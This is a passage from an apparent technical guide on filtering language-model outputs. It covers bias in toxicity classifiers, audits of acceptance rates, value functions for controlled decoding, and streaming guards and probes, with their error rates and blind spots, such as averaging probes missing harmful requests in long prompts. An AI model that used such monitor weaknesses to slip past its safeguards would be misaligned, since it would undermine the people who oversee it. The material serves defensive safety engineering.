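After detoxification, the highest toxicity scores were unreliable. Among continuations that scored above 0.75, people judged far fewer to be toxic than the scores implied, and the gap grew as detoxification became stronger. After the strongest measures, most of these continuations were false positives. A system that combined the strictest data filter with the output filter produced a description of a beer that scored 0.90, an advertisement for music software called "Idiot B+" that scored 0.81, and an offer of double bass and bassoon lessons that scored 0.95.

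As toxic text becomes rarer, false positives make up a larger share of the high scores, even if the classifier hasn't changed. Someone who keeps tuning the system to remove high-scoring text will eventually be removing mostly harmless text.

Mentions of minority groups were especially common in continuations with high toxicity scores. The word "gay" appeared in 0.7% of the ordinary model's continuations, but in 4.1% of those that scored above 0.5. For the model trained on the most strictly filtered data, it appeared in 30.2% of the continuations above 0.5. The figures for "muslim" were 3.9% for the ordinary model and 11.7% for the filtered one. In a rough check of 50 continuations, one researcher judged 32% to be false positives, 34% toxic and the rest unclear.

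### What the filtered models could no longer write

A filtered system can produce fluent, harmless answers and still have lost the ability to write about some people. Welbl and colleagues distinguish *topic coverage*, how well a model handles text about a group, from *dialect coverage*, how well it handles text in the group's own language. (Neither is the same as base-model coverage, which is about how likely the base model is to produce the answers a builder wants.)

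They measured both with *loss*, the average of −ln(p) over the tokens of an existing text, where p is the probability the model gives each token. A higher loss means the model is less likely to write such a text. Training on the most strictly filtered data raised the loss by 0.9 nats per token on the most toxic documents, as intended, but also by 0.17 nats per token on the least toxic ones.

The increase in loss was uneven across groups. On Wikipedia sentences about actors, the ordinary model had almost the same loss for women (3.414) as for men (3.412), but data filtering raised it more for women. Among four ethnic groups, text about Hispanic Americans had the lowest loss before filtering and the largest increase afterwards, while text about European Americans had the smallest increase.

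Filtering also widened a gap between dialects. Even before filtering, loss was 5.53 on tweets in African American English, compared with 4.77 on tweets in English associated with white users. The classifier is a likely cause, because Perspective scored 27.9% of the African American English tweets above 0.5 and only 15.4% of the others. The dialect was also rare to begin with, at 0.07% of the training documents. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) raises the same concern about newer chatbots, whose developers also filter training data, which may make the models worse at handling minority dialects.

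All these gaps come from models trained on filtered data, not from the output filter. There is reason to expect similar damage from an output filter, because if a model reproduced its training data perfectly, filtering its output would leave the same distribution of text as filtering the data. Welbl and colleagues calculated upper limits on how much the output filter could increase loss. At a threshold of 0.01, these ranged from 0.21 nats for text about European Americans and Asian Americans to 0.30 for text about Hispanic Americans and female actors. At a threshold of 0.05, none exceeded 0.05 nats. These small figures don't show that the filter does little damage, because loss barely reflects an output filter's effects.

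### Why loss can hide a missing topic

Suppose a filter releases every text that passes the classifier, and releases a text that fails with some small probability ε. Let p(y) be the base model's probability for a text y of n tokens, c(y) the probability that the filter releases it once drawn, and Z the overall acceptance rate. The filtered system then produces y with probability

q(y) = p(y) × c(y) / Z.

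Since c(y) is at least ε and Z is at most 1, q(y) is at least ε × p(y). Taking −ln of both sides and dividing by n gives the bound that Welbl and colleagues prove:

increase in loss per token ≤ −ln(ε) / n.

The bound holds for any classifier, however biased. If a classifier rejects every text that mentions a female actor, and the filter lets through one rejected text in ten, the filter removes nine tenths of those texts. Yet the loss on a 100-token text rises by at most ln(10)/100, or 0.023 nats per token, from 3.4.

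If the filter lets through only one rejected text in 100 million, the topic is gone for all practical purposes, yet the limit is still only 0.18 nats. If texts on the topic make up 1% of the test set, they add at most 0.0018 to the average loss. (With ε at exactly zero, the loss on a rejected text would be infinite, so the bound needs some leakage, however slight.)

Per-token loss understates the damage because the filter lowers the probability of a whole text once, and averaging spreads that reduction over every token. A large increase in loss on one group's texts is still good evidence of bias, but a small increase doesn't show that those texts pass the filter. To find out, the builder has to look at what the filter rejects.

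### Bias in current guard models

Replacing Perspective with a newer guard model doesn't remove the problem. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested eight language models, four of them built for moderation, on 300 social media posts. Each post contained one of three slurs, aimed at Black people, gay people or women. At least five members of the targeted group had judged whether each use was derogatory or *reclaimed*, meaning the group had adopted the word as a sign of pride or friendship.

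The systems' agreement with the community's majority ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It was lowest for the slur against Black people, where nearly every system scored below zero. WildGuard, a guard model from the Allen Institute for AI, flagged every reclaimed use and nearly every derogatory one. The test is somewhat unfair to WildGuard, whose developers designed it for chatbot conversations rather than free-standing posts. But a guard that flags both uses this consistently can't distinguish them, whatever share of outputs is redrawn.

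ShieldGemma reads its policy from the prompt, so Chance and Chang added a statement that reclaimed language is not a violation. Its F1 score for recognising reclaimed uses, which combines how many it finds with how often it is right, rose from 0.45 to 0.64. But the average violation score fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses and by 0.06 for derogatory ones. Chance and Chang conclude that ShieldGemma had become more lenient rather than better at distinguishing the two. For a filter, most of the effect resembles raising the threshold, which would also let through more abuse.

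Reclaimed slurs are harder to filter correctly on social media than in a chatbot's output. Welbl and colleagues argue that a language model has no identity, so it generally shouldn't use such words itself, though they acknowledge that some applications differ. Dialogue for a novel or a summary of an interview may need to include them. For most output filters, a more pressing problem is that the classifier rejects travel tips and wedding speeches for naming a group.

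Hartmann and colleagues recommend classifiers that take into account who is speaking, who the target is and what came before. An output filter can easily supply much of this, since the speaker is a model and the system already has the conversation. They also warn that errors vary by language. Perspective scored an abusive Hindi word at 0.10 and the same insult in English at 0.97, so a single threshold would release the Hindi word and reject the English one.

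A strict threshold may also lose the benefit of a developer's work to reduce bias in the classifier. Welbl and colleagues point out that Jigsaw focused on reducing bias in Perspective at high scores, because moderators usually act at 0.7 to 0.9. Welbl and colleagues filtered their own data at 0.05 to 0.2, where that work may have had little effect. A builder who picks a very low threshold because drawing another sample takes little compute should test the classifier for bias at that threshold and not rely on published fairness results.

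### Comparing acceptance rates by topic and dialect

An audit can start with the candidates the system already draws. The builder lists the groups, subjects and dialects that matter for the application, writes a few hundred ordinary prompts for each, and records how many candidates pass the filter. Drawing several candidates for each of many prompts gives a better estimate of the pass rate than drawing many candidates for a few prompts, because candidates for the same prompt tend to be similar.

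The overall acceptance rate is no substitute for acceptance rates by topic. If 95% of candidates pass on all other topics but only 40% pass on a topic that makes up 1% of traffic, the overall rate is still about 94.5%.

A low pass rate on one topic doesn't prove that the filter is biased, since the base model may write more abuse about some groups than others. People therefore have to read the rejected candidates. This invented example compares speeches for weddings in general with speeches for gay weddings, and assumes that everything the filter passed was harmless.

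| | Weddings in general | Gay weddings |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates drawn | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Rejected | 50 | 300 |
| Rejected but harmless according to people | 30 | 240 |
| Share of harmless candidates removed | 3% | 26% |

Redrawing can hide this from users, who still get a speech but wait longer for it. When the model can choose the subject, the subjects that the filter rejects more often become rarer in released answers. Suppose that 10% of the base model's love stories are about gay couples, and that the filter passes 60% of those and 95% of the rest. The share about gay couples then falls from 10% of candidates to 6.6% of released stories, without any refusals. The builder can check for this by comparing how often a subject appears in candidates and in released answers.

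### Reading the rejected text

Reviewers should see rejected and released candidates mixed together, without scores, so that the filter's decisions don't influence their judgments. The reviewers should include members of the groups concerned, because members and outsiders often disagree about what is harmful.

Toxic answers are rare among released candidates, so reviewers given a random sample would spend most of their time on non-toxic ones. Welbl and colleagues divided continuations into four score bands, took extra examples from the high bands, and weighted the ratings to correct for the uneven sampling. The same method works for an audit as long as the sample includes enough examples from the low bands for reviewers to find what the classifier misses.

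Reviewers should have written instructions for ambiguous cases before they start. Welbl and colleagues' raters were unsure how to rate neutral reports of crime, abuse quoted in order to condemn it, sarcasm, rudeness towards Nazis and educational text about sex. If one reviewer counts a news report about a hate crime as toxic and another doesn't, the audit can't show whether the filter was right to reject it.

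Rating toxic text is also unpleasant. In a survey during the study, 62% of raters said that the work affected their well-being more than similar tasks without toxic text. The team limited continuations that scored above 0.5 for toxicity to 30% of the total and let raters switch to other work.

### Changing one detail at a time

Matched prompts, which differ only in a group's name or dialect, isolate the effect of that difference. The builder might request toasts to "my brother and his wife" and "my brother and his husband", then compare the acceptance rates, the number of draws and fallbacks, and the quality of the released toasts. To test the classifier alone, the builder can take a toast that passed, change only "wife" to "husband", and score it again. If the new version fails, the failure can't be due to sampling, because the rest of the text is the same.

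Stated identity and dialect need separate tests. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) found that models refused more often when users said they were Black, but less often when users wrote in a dialect. The answers to users who wrote in a dialect were also less sanitised, a difference that an audit counting only refusals would have missed and that could expose those users to more hostile text.

People should also rate the continuations of matched prompts. When Welbl and colleagues gave their strictest data-filtered model tweets to continue, the probability of toxicity measured by Perspective was 22% for tweets in African American English and 14% for the comparison tweets. People rated 100 continuations from each group, and the average toxicity was 0.02 and 0.04, a difference within the margin of error. The gap Perspective measured was probably an error in the classifier, and a builder who relied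 on Perspective alone would have tried to fix the model.

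## Training a model to judge unfinished answers

When a filter scores only finished answers, every rejection wastes a whole draft. A model that could predict from the first few words how an answer was likely to end would avoid much of this waste.

### The value function

A *prefix* is the part of an answer written so far. The *value function*, V, is the probability that the finished answer will pass the filter if the base model continues from a given prefix. Before the first token, V equals the prompt's acceptance rate. After the last token, V is 1 if the answer passes and 0 if it doesn't.

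Suppose a user asks for a reply to a rude email. The base model begins 90% of its answers with "Thank you for your message" (A) and 10% with "Let me be blunt" (B). About 2% of the answers that begin with A turn out toxic, compared with 60% of those that begin with B. If the filter makes no mistakes, V, the probability that the finished answer passes the filter, is 0.98 after A and 0.40 after B. Before the model writes anything, V is 0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.40, or 0.922.

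To apply the constraint at this point, the system multiplies each opening's probability by its V and divides by the total:

| Opening | Base model's share | V | Share × V | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.98 | 0.882 | 95.7% |
| B | 10% | 0.40 | 0.040 | 4.3% |

Rejection sampling produces the same shares by discarding drafts. Of 1,000 drafts, 900 begin with A and 882 of those pass, while 100 begin with B and 40 of those pass. So 40 of the 922 released answers, or 4.3%, begin with B.

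An answer that begins with B can still turn abusive, so the system has to repeat the reweighting at every token. Each step multiplies the base model's probability for a token by V after that token and divides by V before it. Over a whole answer, the intermediate values cancel, which leaves

q(y | x) = p(y | x) × V(finished answer) / V(start).

V is 1 at the end of an answer that passes, 0 at the end of one that fails, and equal to the acceptance rate a at the start. Every passing answer therefore has probability p(y | x) / a, as in rejection sampling, but the system never discards a draft. On a prompt where one candidate in a hundred passes, the system would write one answer instead of a hundred.

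With a perfect value function, filtering would waste no drafts, so the only difficulty is estimating V. A system could estimate it by finishing each prefix many times and counting how many answers pass, but estimating a V of 0.40 to within 0.1 takes about 100 completions, and the system would need an estimate for every plausible next token at every step. Rejection sampling needs only 1.08 drafts on average for the email. The method is therefore worthwhile only if a trained model can estimate V from the prefix alone with little compute.

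### Two ways to learn it

The simplest training method labels prefixes in hindsight. Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, gave every prefix the verdict on the finished text it came from. An answer of 200 tokens that fails the filter yields 200 training examples, all labelled 0, even though its first few words may be harmless. Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, write the loss for one answer as

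½ × Σₜ (V̂(x, y₁…yₜ) − r)²,

where V̂ is the trained model's estimate, r is the final verdict, and the sum runs over all the answer's prefixes. Any single label is crude, but the errors average out. For opening B, 40% of the labels are 1 and 60% are 0, and the prediction with the lowest average squared error is 0.40, the correct value. This works only if the base model wrote the answers, because V describes how that model finishes a prefix.

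The other method uses the arithmetic that gave 0.922. V at the start was the average of V after each opening, weighted by the opening's probability. The same relation, known as the Bellman identity, holds at every later step. CD-Q, the method that Mudgal and colleagues propose, trains each estimate to agree with the average of the next ones:

½ × Σₜ (V̂(x, y₁…yₜ) − vₜ)²,

where vₜ = Σ_z p(z | x, y₁…yₜ) × V̂(x, y₁…yₜ, z) for an unfinished answer, with z running over all possible next tokens, and vₜ = r for a finished one. Each update treats vₜ as a fixed number. Otherwise training could lower the loss by moving the target towards the prediction.

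CD-Q can learn from any answers that have verdicts, including another model's, but it needs the base model's next-token probabilities during training. A developer who rents a model that returns only text can't supply them. FUDGE can train on text alone, though it needs new answers whenever the base model changes.

For opening B, FUDGE's target is 0 or 1, depending on how one draft ended, while CD-Q's target is an average over the possible next tokens. CD-Q's targets are therefore less noisy, but they depend on the model's own current estimates, and the score at the end of an answer affects the targets for early prefixes only gradually. When Mudgal and colleagues trained both to predict the length of replies, FUDGE's predictions were much noisier. On human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness, the two did equally well, but both were fairly inaccurate even when given the whole text.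 Each picked the preferred of two finished answers about 63% of the time, compared with 71% for a model trained directly on finished answers and 50% for guessing.

### Labelling and rare toxic endings

Both methods need one label per answer rather than one per prefix, and an automatic classifier can provide it. Yang and Klein sampled 10 million texts from GPT-2 to train predictors for rhyming couplets. In *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (2026), Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues used far fewer, with 16 or 24 answers to each of 5,000 prompts (80,000 to 120,000 in total), and had an 8-billion-parameter language model label them. At 0.45 seconds per text, the approximate speed of the 8-billion-parameter guard in the earlier comparison, labelling 120,000 answers would take about 15 hours on one processor.

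Generating that many answers takes compute too. On the email prompt, even a perfect value function saves only 0.085 drafts per released answer, so it would take about 1.4 million released answers to save as many drafts as were generated for its training data. If the acceptance rate were 10%, it would save nine drafts per answer, and about 13,000 answers would be enough.

The trained model also learns the classifier's mistakes. If the classifier rejects most wedding toasts to two husbands, a system that reweights tokens by V will avoid the subject, so auditors will have no rejected toasts to read.

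Rare toxic endings are hard to learn to predict. Suppose answers pass 98% of the time, except after one opening that starts one answer in 1,000 and leads to a toxic ending 60% of the time. A model that always predicts a 0.98 probability of passing has an average squared error of about 0.0202. Learning the correct value for the dangerous opening lowers this by only 0.0003, so training only weakly pushes the model toward that value. Among 120,000 answers, only about 120 would begin that way.

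Builders can collect more answers to prompts that provoke abuse, or give toxic examples more weight in training. Einbinder and colleagues gave unsafe answers a weight of 0.7 and safe ones 0.3, and used a *focal loss*, which also reduces the weight of examples the model already predicts well. They did this even though about 14% to 21% of their answers were unsafe, a much higher share than most products would see.

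With such weights, the model's output is no longer the true probability. Under a weighted cross-entropy loss, leaving out the focal adjustment, the best prediction for opening B is 0.3 × 0.4 / (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.6), or 0.22 instead of 0.40. For A it is 0.95 instead of 0.98. Reweighting the openings by these numbers would give B a share of 2.5% instead of the correct 4.3%. Anyone who trains on weighted or artificially balanced data should therefore convert the output back to a probability before using it as V.

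### A separate model, a head or a probe

A value function can be a separate language model that reads the prefix. Mudgal and colleagues fine-tuned theirs from the same small model that generated the answers, so they had to run two models of equal size. Yang and Klein used much smaller networks in their method, FUDGE. A separate model needs no access to the base model's internals. FUDGE's predictor can also work with a new base model that divides text into the same tokens, although its estimates will still describe the old model's behaviour.

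A *value head* is a small network that takes the base model's *hidden states* as input. Hidden states are the numbers the base model computes for each token to predict the next token. Because the head reuses them, it doesn't have to process the text from scratch. Einbinder and colleagues' head has three layers and about 34 million weights, less than half a percent of the 7 billion in one of the models they used it with.

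A *linear probe* is simpler still. It multiplies each hidden number by a learned weight and adds up the results. According to *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which describes safeguards for Anthropic's Claude models, a probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate 4-billion-parameter classifier needs about 8 billion.

A judge that adds little compute can be as accurate as a separate classifier that uses much more. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues compared ways of detecting prompts that sought information about biological weapons in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*. A linear probe did about as well as a separate classifier that used 2% as much compute as the main model. A retrained copy of the main model's last layer did slightly better than a separate classifier that used 25%.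 They put the extra compute at about 0.1% for the probe and 4.25% for the retrained layer, but these figures are illustrative because the real ones are confidential. Retraining more layers brought no clear improvement.

These results may not carry over to every constraint. Yang and Klein found that predictors given GPT-2's last hidden layer were very poor at metre and rhyme, while small networks given the text itself learned both. Whether a reply is turning hostile probably affects the next word more directly than its metre does, so hidden states should be more informative about toxicity, but a builder needs to test this.

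Heads and probes also work only with the model they were trained on. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) notes that its probe enforces one fixed policy on one model and needs access to that model's activations. Builders who use a hosted model can't train such a probe, and those who run their own have to retrain it after every upgrade.

### Stopping a draft early

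The simplest use of V is to abandon a draft once its value falls below a threshold. On the email prompt, a threshold of 0.5 would stop every draft that begins with B. If the opening takes up 5% of an answer, the system would then generate the equivalent of 1.03 full answers per released answer instead of 1.08. But no released answer would begin with B, although 40% of the drafts that begin that way would have passed.

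A lower threshold loses fewer good drafts, and there is a simple limit on how many. Out of 1,000 drafts for the email, 78 on average would end up toxic. Take the drafts whose V falls below a threshold c, each at the moment when it first does so. Less than a share c of them would have passed, so the good drafts among them number less than c/(1 − c) times the toxic ones, of which there are at most 78. With c at 0.1, the system loses at most about 9 of the 922 good drafts, or 0.9%. Einbinder and colleagues prove the general result that, for a prompt with acceptance rate a, the share of good drafts that ever fall below c is at most

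c / (1 − c) × (1 − a) / a.

This holds for the true V but not for an estimate. Einbinder and colleagues therefore calibrate the threshold on held-out answers that ended safely. They record the lowest estimated value each answer reaches, then set the threshold so that only a small share of these lows, such as 5%, fall below it. The false-stop rate then stays within the chosen limit on average, however poor the estimator, provided new prompts resemble the held-out ones. A poor estimator requires a lower threshold, so it catches fewer toxic drafts.

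### Why a streaming guard isn't a value function

Several developers have released *streaming guards*, which score an answer while the model writes it. They are mostly used in chatbots that show each word as it is written, where a check at the end comes too late. These guards should respond only once the text has become harmful, because cutting off a visible reply at "Let me be blunt" would annoy users. By contrast, V falls earlier, when harm becomes likely.

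The training data for Qwen3Guard-Stream, a guard from Alibaba's Qwen team, shows the difference between a prefix that is already unsafe and one that is only likely to lead to unsafe text. In *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2025) had several language models finish each prefix of a harmful answer and checked whether at least 85% of the completions were unsafe or controversial. This is close to estimating V by brute force. But some harmless prefixes met the threshold because the models tended to continue them with unsafe or controversial text, so another model also had to judge the prefix itself unsafe.

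*Constitutional Classifiers++* describes the same problem in terms of the loss. If two conversations share a harmless beginning and only one turns harmful, ordinary training gives the shared part a score of 0.5, which is correct for a value function but close to a false alarm for a guard. The paper's solution is to weight each token's loss by exp(zₜ/τ), divided by the sum of these terms over the conversation, where zₜ is the probe's score and τ controls how strongly the weighting favours high scores. Low-scoring tokens then hardly count, so the harmless beginning of a harmful conversation can keep its low score. If such a guard is used as a value function, its estimates will be too optimistic until the abuse begins.

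Detecting where harm begins requires more detailed labels. *Kelp* (2025) describes an earlier dataset of 29,000 prompts and responses with labels down to individual tokens. *NExT-Guard* (2026) calls the need for such labels a major obstacle and avoids it by monitoring signals already present inside a guard trained on finished answers.

### Accuracy and delay

A guard that scores every token has many chances to raise a false alarm. If each token had an independent 0.01% chance of triggering one, a harmless answer of 1,000 tokens would trigger at least one 9.5% of the time. Qwen3Guard-Stream therefore flags an answer only after two consecutive suspicious tokens, and the probe in *Constitutional Classifiers++* averages its scores over neighbouring tokens. *SentGuard* (2026) checks whole sentences while the model continues writing, and shows users only those that pass. Lenin and colleagues note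 that guards must still choose between acting early, which may interrupt a legitimate explanation, and waiting, which lets harmful text through.

Qwen3Guard-Stream's F1 score is about two points lower than that of the version that reads finished answers, because it judges partial text. On 813 answers in which people had marked the first harmful sentence, its first flag fell in that sentence about 86% of the time. Outputs that included a model's reasoning were harder, and the guard detected unsafe content within the first 128 tokens in about 67% of those cases.

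A streaming guard also processes each token only once. A full-answer guard that checks a 1,024-token answer every 32 tokens, starting from the beginning each time, processes about 16,900 tokens. Zhao and colleagues also tested a system that held back 40 tokens, rewound when the guard flagged the text and tried again up to five times. Users waited for an average of 70 extra tokens, or 101 when the model reasoned first, on a test set made up mostly of harmful prompts.

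Probes and retrained final layers add less delay than a separate classifier because they run while the main model is generating. *PGuard* (2026), for example, scores the text so far in the same pass that predicts the next token. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a separate classifier would add at least one pass of delay.

### Overhead in production

Anthropic's published figures show how quickly the compute has fallen. Its first system, in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 real conversations. *Constitutional Classifiers++* compares four later designs:

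| Design | Relative compute | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads prompt and answer together | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one if flagged | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Linear probe, then a classifier if flagged | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The last design adds little compute because the probe sends only about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier. If the probe uses 0.1% of the main model's compute and the classifier would use 25% to check all traffic, the total is 0.1% plus 5.5% of 25%, or about 1.5%. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports an actual overhead of roughly 1% on traffic to Claude Opus 4. False alarms from the probe are acceptable because a flag leads only to a second check. For flagged conversations, the system takes a weighted average of the two scores, with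 a weight of 0.55 on the probe's.

A toxicity filter would probably have higher overhead and refuse more often than Anthropic's classifiers, which detect help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Few users discuss those weapons, whereas rudeness, slang and arguments are common.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) tested probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language model monitor. When Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the 8% of cases where the probe was least certain, the combination made fewer errors than either alone, though the margins of error were wide. The team's chosen probe wrongly flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding prompts and 6.7% of harmless questions about cybersecurity, compared with 0.3% and 14.1% for Gemini 2.5 Flash alone.

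In tests by Kramár and colleagues, a probe that averaged its scores over every token missed 99% of harmful requests in prompts of up to a million tokens, because the harmless text lowered the average. Another probe relied on the highest-scoring tokens and missed none, but flagged 82% of harmless long prompts. They chose a probe that took the highest average over any ten neighbouring tokens, which missed about 3% of harmful requests and flagged about 1% of harmless prompts. Training on long prompts was another option, but it was 22 times as expensive. Kramár and colleagues tested only prompts, as did Cunningham and colleagues, so neither study measures how well a probe judges an unfinished answer.

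### After the draft stops

Stopping a failing draft early saves computation, but the system still has to generate another draft or return the fallback. As Einbinder and colleagues note, a check that blocks a response doesn't determine what the model should write instead.

If one candidate in a hundred passes, the system still starts a hundred drafts on average. Stopping every failed draft a tenth of the way through, without losing any good ones, would cut the tokens generated from 100 full answers' worth to about 11. To get closer to one answer's worth, the system has to use V to choose tokens.

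## Steering generation with a value function

Multiplying each token's probability by V reproduces the filter without discarding any drafts, but only if V is exact. Real systems use an estimate of V. Some use it to reweight tokens or rule them out, and others use it to choose between short blocks of text or partial answers.

### Reweighting every token

Mudgal and colleagues weight tokens by an exponential of V instead of V itself. In their method, controlled decoding, each possible next token z gets a probability proportional to

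p(z | x, y₁…yₜ) × exp(λ × V(x, y₁…yₜ, z)).

The builder chooses λ, which sets how strongly V affects the draw. The system then repeats four steps:

1. Run the base model to get the probability of each possible next token.
2. Run the value model to get V after each of those tokens.
3. Multiply each probability by exp(λV) and rescale.
4. Draw a token and add it to the answer.

At each token, this rule maximises λ times the expected gain in V, minus the KL divergence from the base model's next-token probabilities. A filter's divergence applies to the whole answer, so the two methods solve different problems.

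The base model begins 10% of its answers to the email prompt with "Let me be blunt" (B), and an exact filter lowers this to 4.3%.

| λ | Share of answers that begin with B |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 1 | 5.9% |
| 2 | 3.4% |
| 10 | 0.03% |

A λ of about 1.5 would match the filter here, but not at the end of the answer, where V is 1 for a passing ending and 0 for a failing one. The filter gives failing endings zero probability, while a λ of 1.5 leaves a failing ending 22% of its weight relative to a passing one. Setting λ to 10 almost eliminates failing endings, but it also eliminates nearly all answers that begin with B, 40% of which would have passed. No single λ reproduces the filtered distribution. FUDGE, an older method by Yang and Klein, multiplies by the predicted probability itself, so it would reproduce that distribution exactly if its predictions were exact.

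Reweighting lets the user watch the answer appear word by word. Mudgal and colleagues need only one call to the value model per token, because it outputs V for every possible next token at once. A value head that takes the base model's hidden states as input can't do this, since the base model has to process a token before the head can score it. Einbinder and colleagues implemented controlled decoding with such a head, drawing 40 tokens from the base model at each step and reweighting only those.

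### Ruling out tokens with a low value

Einbinder and colleagues' own method, value-filtered decoding, leaves most tokens alone:

1. Draw a next token from the base model and estimate V with that token added.
2. If V is at least c, keep the token.
3. Otherwise draw 39 more tokens and keep the first for which V reaches c.
4. If all 40 fall short, keep the one with the highest V.

With the true V, a suitable token always exists if the prompt's acceptance rate is at least c, because V before a token is the average of V after it. V is either 1 or 0 at the end of an answer, so every finished answer would pass if the 40 draws always included a suitable token.

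The released answers would still differ from the filter's. With c at 0.3, both openings of the email pass and B keeps its 10% share, while at 0.5 B disappears. No value of c gives B the 4.3% share it has under the filter. A low c, like a token mask, also lets the model begin an answer that is likely to fail and intervenes only near the end.

A low c has the advantage of rarely changing an answer that would have passed anyway. The earlier limit on how many good drafts the system loses by stopping early applies here too, since both methods act when V falls below c. This limit is much more useful on easy prompts than on hard ones. With c at 0.1, it is 0.9% of good answers to the email, but 100% on a prompt where one candidate in ten passes.

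When V is estimated, Einbinder and colleagues set c by the calibration described earlier, with α as the largest share of safe answers that the filter may change. The measured share of safe answers changed followed α closely. The table shows their results on HH-RLHF, a set of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness. Harmlessness is the share of answers that a judge model labels safe. The base model's share was 0.84.

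| α | Answers left unchanged | Harmlessness | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 83% | 0.830 | 68.9 |
| 0.25 | 64% | 0.895 | 65.4 |
| 0.45 | 44% | 0.935 | 61.7 |
| 0.65 | 31% | 0.960 | 57.4 |
| 0.85 | 13% | 0.960 | 44.7 |

Harmlessness didn't improve at the strictest limit on unnecessary changes. The gains came from settings that allowed the filter to change a large share of good answers. In the main comparison, the filter raised harmlessness from 0.84 to 0.935 on HH-RLHF (α = 0.45), compared with 0.905 for controlled decoding; from 0.76 to 0.935 on PKU-SafeRLHF (α = 0.85), compared with 0.795; and from 0.86 to 0.925 on BeaverTails (α = 0.65), compared with 0.885. But the team ran controlled decoding with λ at 0.2, the weakest of the five settings it tried elsewhere, so that both methods would satisfy roughly the same constraint on V.

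The same judge, Llama 3.1 8B, labelled the value head's training data and graded the results. If it systematically mislabels some harmless answers as unsafe, the head learns to avoid them and the grade goes up. The team checked the judge against their own opinion on 280 examples and agreed with it on 91.4%, after revising its instructions to improve agreement. Under those instructions, any slur is unsafe, even one quoted in order to condemn it. A system steered by these labels would therefore avoid some legitimate educational answers.

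Helpfulness on HH-RLHF fell from 0.50 to 0.42 between the loosest and the most aggressive settings. Part of this fall is desirable, because the judge counted compliance with a harmful request as helpful.

The filter had to use a token below the threshold in fewer than 10% of answers in every setting except the most aggressive one on HH-RLHF, where it did so in about 70%. Drawing 10 or 80 tokens instead of 40 made no clear difference to harmlessness.

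Some interventions made the answer worse. When a user asked how to make a Molotov cocktail, the base model declined and suggested legal alternatives. The filtered version began with the same disclaimer but started to describe the device partway through a sentence.

### Checking one block at a time

Both methods so far evaluate V at every token. A system can instead generate a block of, say, 50 tokens, check it, and redraw only that block if it fails. This helps most with long answers. In the earlier example, where each token has a 0.1% chance of making the answer toxic, rejection sampling needs about 149 full drafts for a 5,000-token answer. A 50-token block passes with probability 0.999⁵⁰, or 95.1%, and needs 1.05 draws on average.

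| Block length | Average draws per block | Tokens generated for a 5,000-token answer |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.05 | 5,260 |
| 500 | 1.65 | 8,250 |
| 1,000 | 2.72 | 13,600 |
| 5,000 (whole answer) | 149 | 744,000 |

Checking every 50 tokens adds about 5% to the tokens generated, because the system discards only the block that contains a fault.

Redrawing text block by block assumes that a fault can be detected in the block that causes it. If a harmless-looking paragraph leads the model to an insult 200 tokens later, an ordinary classifier passes the paragraph, and the system can only redraw the later block that contains the insult. A value function could give the paragraph a low score before the insult is generated.

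Redrawing failed blocks gives the exact filtered distribution in this example because every clean block leaves the same chance of finishing cleanly. It wouldn't on the email prompt, where both openings are clean, so B would keep its 10% share. To correct this, the system could accept each block with a probability equal to V after the block divided by the highest V that any block could reach, which would be exact with the true V.

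### Choosing the best of K blocks

Mudgal and colleagues use blocks differently, in what amounts to best-of-n applied repeatedly:

1. Draw K continuations of M tokens each from the base model.
2. Estimate V after each one.
3. Keep the continuation with the highest V and discard the rest.
4. Repeat from there until a kept block ends the answer.

For the same number of candidates, this method generates about as many tokens as best-of-n, but the user waits for M tokens instead of a full answer. It needs K/M value estimates per released token, or about 0.2 with six candidate blocks of 32 tokens each.

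The team first tried to make replies longer, since length is easy to measure and can't be exploited the way a learned reward can. With K = 6, blockwise selection matched best-of-50 in both length and KL divergence while using about an eighth as many candidates. This worked with the value model trained on the Bellman identity but not with the one trained on final verdicts, probably because the latter's length predictions were noisy.

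On helpfulness and harmlessness, reweighting single tokens brought little improvement. Blockwise selection did much better, but it didn't match best-of-n with either value model. Best-of-n had the advantage of scoring answers with the full reward model, which was more accurate than both value models even on finished answers. Oddly, blockwise selection did match best-of-n when the team used one of the value models, without retraining it, on a larger model from the same family.

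For toxicity, always picking the best of K candidate blocks changes the model more than necessary. The KL divergence can grow by up to ln(K) − (K − 1)/K per block. For K = 6, that is up to 0.96 nats per block, or 96 nats over the 100 blocks of the long answer. Redrawing only the blocks that fail gives a divergence of 5 nats, the same as filtering the whole answer.

Studies differ on how block length affects win rates. Mudgal and colleagues tested blocks of up to 32 tokens and found that longer ones improved win rates more for the same KL divergence. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models*, found that win rates fell on the same kind of data as blocks grew from 16 to 256 tokens. But they held K fixed instead of the divergence, and shorter blocks give the system more choices and let it move further from the base model. On a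 second dataset, blocks of 16 and 32 tokens improved the lowest-scoring objective more than blocks of 4 or 128. Son and colleagues suggest that very short blocks may differ too little for the value function to tell them apart.

They also measured speed, with Gemma 2 2B on one A100 graphics processor:

| Method | Seconds per 100 tokens |
|---|---|
| Base model | 0.32 |
| Best-of-16 | 1.0 |
| Best of 16 blocks, 16 tokens each | 3.14 |

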